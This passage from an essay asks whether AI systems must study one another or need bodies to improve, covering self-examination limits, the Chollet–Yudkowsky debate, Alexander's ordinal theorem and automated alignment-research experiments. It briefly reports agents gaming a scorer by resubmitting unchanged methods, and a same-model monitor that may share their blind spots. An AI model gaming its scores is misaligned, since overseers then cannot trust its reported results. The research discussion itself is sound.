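| Its code | None, by Kleene's theorem | Little, since it could already read its weights |
| Its present state | No complete record from inside (Breuer) | It can record the copy's whole state, but not the examiner's |
| Its future behaviour | No method that works for every program (Turing, Rice) | It can run the copy on any input, but not on every input |
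| Why it works | No general proof that its own proofs are true (Löb), and unreliable self-reports | It can change parts of the copy and measure the effect, but may misread the results |

Pausing the copy avoids Breuer's limit because the examiner is no longer part of what it examines. It also avoids the contradiction in Wolpert's proof, since a paused copy gives no answers about the examiner. Löb's theorem still applies because it concerns the axioms that the examiner and the copy share, which pausing doesn't change.

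Running the copy shows exactly how it responds to a given input, as long as the system also repeats any random choices. But there are far too many inputs to try them all. A network that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible inputs that are ten pieces long. Testing a sample can miss rare faults. If the copy failed on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and the system could pass it on to its successor.

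Finding out why the copy works is harder, even with access to all its activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read activations and describe what they represent. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 answers about which numbers a short piece of code could produce. It made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

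An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the results of such changes. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

The agent was not allowed to change the prompts or the activations, because it could then have found the answer by experiment. The system in the data centre has no such restriction. It can rename the inputs, or switch off part of the copy's network and measure which abilities suffer. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations each ran 5 to 15 experiments on prompts and cost roughly $1 to $2, so the system could afford many thousands of them. It would learn something about the causes of its behaviour from each one, without needing any special way of knowing itself.

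The system that plans the experiments still has the same training as the copy it studies, so it may never think to test the conditions in which both fail. An examiner with different weaknesses would be more likely to think of those tests. In the strict case, the system could get such an examiner only by training one on the data it already has.

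## Whether machines must study one another, and whether they must be robots

Premise 6 claims that machines can improve only as members of a community and that the members need bodies. The first claim could mean several things, because members can pass on techniques, divide up work and check each other's results without examining how the others are built. Evidence that communities help therefore isn't necessarily evidence that machines must study one another.

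### Turing's isolated man

Alan Turing argued in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, as quoted on the site Quotewise, that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. He thought a man has to spend his first twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a few discoveries of his own and pass them on. Turing concluded that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques.

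He called this cultural search. Langdon's bibliographic notes on the report list it beside intellectual search, which a single mind can do, and genetical search, which is evolution. The notes also show that Turing did not think the searcher needed a body. He considered building an artificial man and letting it roam the countryside, but proposed a brain without a body that would work on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics. He thought the roaming machine was probably the surer way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical.

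In training, a language model absorbs other people's techniques, roughly as Turing's young man does in twenty years. It would therefore belong to the human community in Turing's sense even if it never interacted with another machine. If it were sealed in a data centre, it would lack people's later discoveries. Copies of the model could replace those only in subjects they could investigate from inside the data centre.

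### Can one mind do what a civilisation does?

In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, used a similar view to argue against an intelligence explosion. He holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. In his view, no individual could build a superhuman AI, and building one will take countless people a very long time. He infers that such an AI could not build a better one by itself either.

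He accepts that civilisation improves itself, but thinks it does so at a roughly steady pace. Whenever one part improves, other parts hold it back. As scientific knowledge grows, for instance, researchers need longer training and understand a smaller part of their field.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. After three days of playing against itself, the program overtook human players, who had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations. Yudkowsky also cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. He thinks human groups combine their abilities badly because speech is slow and every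 newborn has to learn everything from scratch.

The chess game is weak evidence against Chollet, because Kasparov had learned from generations of other players. AlphaGo Zero had no such teachers and learned by playing only against copies of itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody has shown that a machine could learn to do science in the same way. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between the two kinds of learning, which is a reason to doubt that the obstacle is permanent but doesn't show that a machine can overcome it.

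Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about what slows AI research down. Chollet says brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast while still using ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. That would mean faster thinking could shorten all but about 2% of the time the research takes. The compute objection is a more precise version of this dispute, and it is about chips rather than whether machines must study one another.

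*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technological artefacts. Chollet emphasises this kind of ability. An AI system inside an AI lab has plenty of techne for AI research, since it can use the lab's code, computers and library, but much less for medicine.

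Even if Chollet is right that improvement takes a community, that community might consist of programs running in a data centre. Yudkowsky says it makes little practical difference whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, provided that it pursues its goals coherently. A critic therefore has to show that a hundred programs would lack something that a hundred people have.

### Communities of people and machines

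Heylighen answers that the programs would lack contact with the world. He expects superhuman intelligence to come from the Global Brain, a network that organises itself through the internet. Computers contribute memory and calculation to it, while billions of people contribute their senses, their values and their ability to act, so the network already has the bodies it needs.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect a mixed community. They think the next explosion will come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city. In their view, intelligence has always grown by forming larger social units. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then put some of it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep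 grain accounts without understanding the accounts' role in the wider economy.

Their most direct evidence comes from inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a chain of thought before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that these chains contain something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. Training that rewarded only correct answers made this more common. When the researchers strengthened the conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose, which suggests that the debate helps produce correct answers.

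This finding weakens the claim that a machine needs other machines, because one set of weights produced the whole debate. The historical argument is not decisive either. Human intelligence may have grown through groups because people couldn't enlarge their brains or copy their memories, and software has neither limitation.

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to examine each other for a different reason, which is that nobody should have to trust a powerful system to regulate itself. They propose, for example, that a labour department's AI should audit a company's hiring algorithm. The need for such checks is a good reason for machines to study one another, whether or not doing so makes them more intelligent.

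### Alexander's theorem

The mathematician Samuel Alexander comes closest to proving that a machine can't improve alone. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander considers a machine that does nothing except list the facts it knows, forever, and that knows everything that follows logically from them.

Alexander measures a machine's intelligence in ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω is the first one larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other counting numbers, and it is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander ranks some computer programs by giving each an ordinal.

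- A program that prints nothing has rank 0.
- A program that prints only ranked programs has the smallest rank above all of theirs. If it prints just the rank-0 program, it has rank 1. If it prints programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, it has rank ω.

A program that prints itself has no rank, because its rank would have to be higher than itself. The machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the programs it knows to be ranked. Alexander argues that this measures something real, because every method of constructing higher ranks eventually reaches a limit, and finding a new method takes creativity and the ability to generalise.

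Now suppose that machine X designs machine Y, knows Y's code, and knows that everything Y believes is true. The proof has three steps.

1. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every program Y would ever recognise as ranked.
2. X knows that Y is right about all of them, so X knows that P is ranked too.
3. P's rank is the smallest ordinal above everything it prints, which is exactly Y's intelligence. Since X recognises P, X must be more intelligent than Y.

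For instance, if Y recognised programs of every finite rank and no others, its intelligence would be ω. P would also have rank ω, and X would score at least ω + 1.

So under these assumptions, a lone machine can't design a machine more intelligent than itself. A line of such machines also has to end, because a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. But the line could be extremely long. A machine at ω might design one at a trillion, which could then have a trillion descendants. As with the Löbian obstacle, the problem comes from requiring a designer to be certain about its successor.

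### Two parents who keep secrets

Alexander found that collaboration avoids the result. Suppose two machines each write part of a third machine's code and hide that part from the other. Neither has the whole code, so neither can write program P, and the third machine might be more intelligent than both.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares this with a law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Even a plant that normally fertilises itself will occasionally cross with another. Alexander argues that an endless line of truthful machines, each known by its maker to be truthful, must likewise sometimes include a machine with more than one maker. He therefore suggests that people who want robust AI should build many different kinds, while people who want to limit its spread might build only one.

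This supports collaboration but not peer study, so it does not support premise 6. The theorem does not limit the parents because neither knows the other's work. If they studied the child's code together, each would know all of it and the limit would apply again. Two machines also could not study each other completely in Alexander's sense, because if each knew the other's code and knew that the other believed only truths, each would have to be more intelligent than the other.

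Near-identical copies also gain little from the escape. Alexander notes that if one machine designed both parents alone, and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still rank below that original machine.

Real AI systems don't meet Alexander's conditions. A model that helps train its successor may be able to read all the successor's code and weights, but it can't know that the successor believes only truths, and a language model almost certainly believes some falsehoods. Labs rely on tests instead, and the theorem doesn't restrict a designer who does the same.

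Alexander's proof also concerns design without outside help. To deal with a successor that learns from the world, he gives the designer all of the successor's observations before comparing the two. The designer stays ahead only because of this step. When it finished its design, the designer may have known much less than the successor knows now. So the help a machine needs could be new data or a human colleague instead of a second machine.

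The measure may matter least to an intelligence explosion. Alexander grants that a successor could be faster and better at solving problems while ranking lower on it. AlphaZero's programmers knew its code and still couldn't beat it at chess. A line of machines might likewise lose knowledge of very large ordinals with every generation and still become far better than people at AI research.

### AI systems that examine and repair others

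Some machines already study one another. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons, or small calculating units, of an older model, GPT-2, an approach called automated interpretability. GPT-4 looked at passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. To test the description, GPT-4 used it to predict how active the neuron would be on other passages. GPT-4 produced descriptions for about 300,000 neurons, but only slightly more than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The newer tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested also produced a lot of description but little explanation.

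A model can be repaired without being fully explained. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models from other developers. These included deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

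Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agent then posted the result to a forum that the other agents could read, and tried something else. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

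A method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved, so raising a model's result on a test from 60% to 80% counted as half. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests so that a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents never saw. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

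Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, which took them 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human proposal both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

The contest was uneven because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning score was the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Still, running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

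The experiment shows that software can examine other software and improve its behavior. The agents weren't trying to make the models more intelligent. In most of the work, the agents were far more capable than the models they repaired, so the two were hardly peers.

In a smaller trial that came closer to peer study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An examiner can therefore be useful without being more intelligent than the machine it examines, at least where people have already decided what to measure.

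In one part of the study, five agents working on sycophancy scored 23.3% when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. This suggests that working as a community helps, although each condition ran only once. The agents shared results and code but did not examine each other, so limited contact may be enough.

### Copies with the same blind spots

The five agents on each team ran on the same model, which could make them poor at finding one another's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses one fault in ten. Three reviewers who make mistakes independently will together miss only one in a thousand, but three identical copies that miss the same faults will still miss one in ten. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' agents tended to fail on the same problems, so they were closer to the second case.

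Chen and colleagues' agents also tended to choose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers, selected or rewritten to be less sycophantic. For power seeking, 95% belonged to one family of training methods. The published literature strongly favoured these approaches, so a team of different models that read the same papers might have converged on them too.

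Yet the lack of variety did little visible harm. Teams that tried a wider range of ideas didn't score higher, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help. When the agents could use only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel, they scored as well as before or better on the target tests. In a separate behavioural audit, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

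This is probably because the scoring program told each agent whether a method had worked, so the agents didn't have to notice their own mistakes. Blind spots are more dangerous when nothing outside the group checks the results. Chen and colleagues had to rely on Claude Opus 4.8 to review suspected cheating by agents that ran on the same model. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. If the reviewer and the agents shared a blind spot, the reviewer may have missed some cases.

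A community of copies could become more varied if each copy kept learning from different experience. Robots in different factories encounter different problems, but so do copies without bodies that work for different customers. A system with a network connection could also consult models from other developers.

### Robots that watch other robots

Some robots learn about others by watching them. In 2021, Boyuan Chen, Carl Vondrick and Hod Lipson of Columbia University reported an experiment in which one machine observed a small robot that drove towards any green circle it could see. The observer saw the whole scene through an overhead camera, but a box sometimes hid the circle from the robot. After about two hours of watching, the observer correctly predicted the robot's goal and path in 98 of 100 trials, although the researchers had not built in the fact that the robot's view was limited.

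The researchers saw this as a primitive form of empathy or theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent sees and wants. The observer was a neural network that learned from pictures, so it needed a camera but no limbs. The laboratory's better-known work since then is on robots that model their own bodies. Bongard suggested that the same methods could be used on other robots, much like the 2021 experiment. None of these robots redesigned another or made it more intelligent.

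As a way to study a machine's thinking, watching its body has serious disadvantages.

| | One robot watches another | One program examines a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Only what shows in movements, shape and sound | All the code, weights and activations |
| Repeatability | Position, lighting and wear differ each time | Exact, if the program also repeats any random choices |
| Speed | As fast as the robot moves | As fast as the chips allow, with many copies at once |
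| Cost | A robot, space and repairs | Computing time and storage |

Suppose an examiner wants to see how a machine behaves in 1,000 situations that each take ten minutes. One robot working around the clock would need almost seven days. A data centre with enough chips could run 1,000 copies of the program at once and finish in ten minutes.

The robots could send each other their weights and recordings, but then they would be doing what the copies do, and their arms and legs would contribute nothing. Premise 6 holds only if examining a machine's software and observing it with an ordinary camera would miss something worth learning about it.

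### When the machine to improve is a body

The most obvious thing robots might need to study in one another is the body. A copy of a robot's weights shows how it will try to grip a cup, but not how far its tendons have stretched or whether a fingertip has worn smooth. Two hands from the same production line can differ slightly in friction and strength. Simulations leave much of this out, so somebody has to press, pull and measure the real hand. Another robot could do that well. It could reach places the first robot can't see, hold a part steady while the first robot moves, or take part in tests that need two bodies, such as passing a tool between them. The robot metabolism experiment showed that one robot can also supply another with parts.

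Even here, the examiner doesn't have to be a robot of the same kind. A fixed test bench can pull on a finger thousands of times, and a technician can replace the finger. Robots become hard to do without only when there are too many of them for people to look after. If each robot needed an hour's inspection a month and a technician could do 150 inspections a month, a million robots would need about 6,700 technicians, which a large company could employ. A hundred billion robots would need about 670 million technicians, so robots would have to maintain one another, but that many robots could exist only after an enormous industrial expansion.
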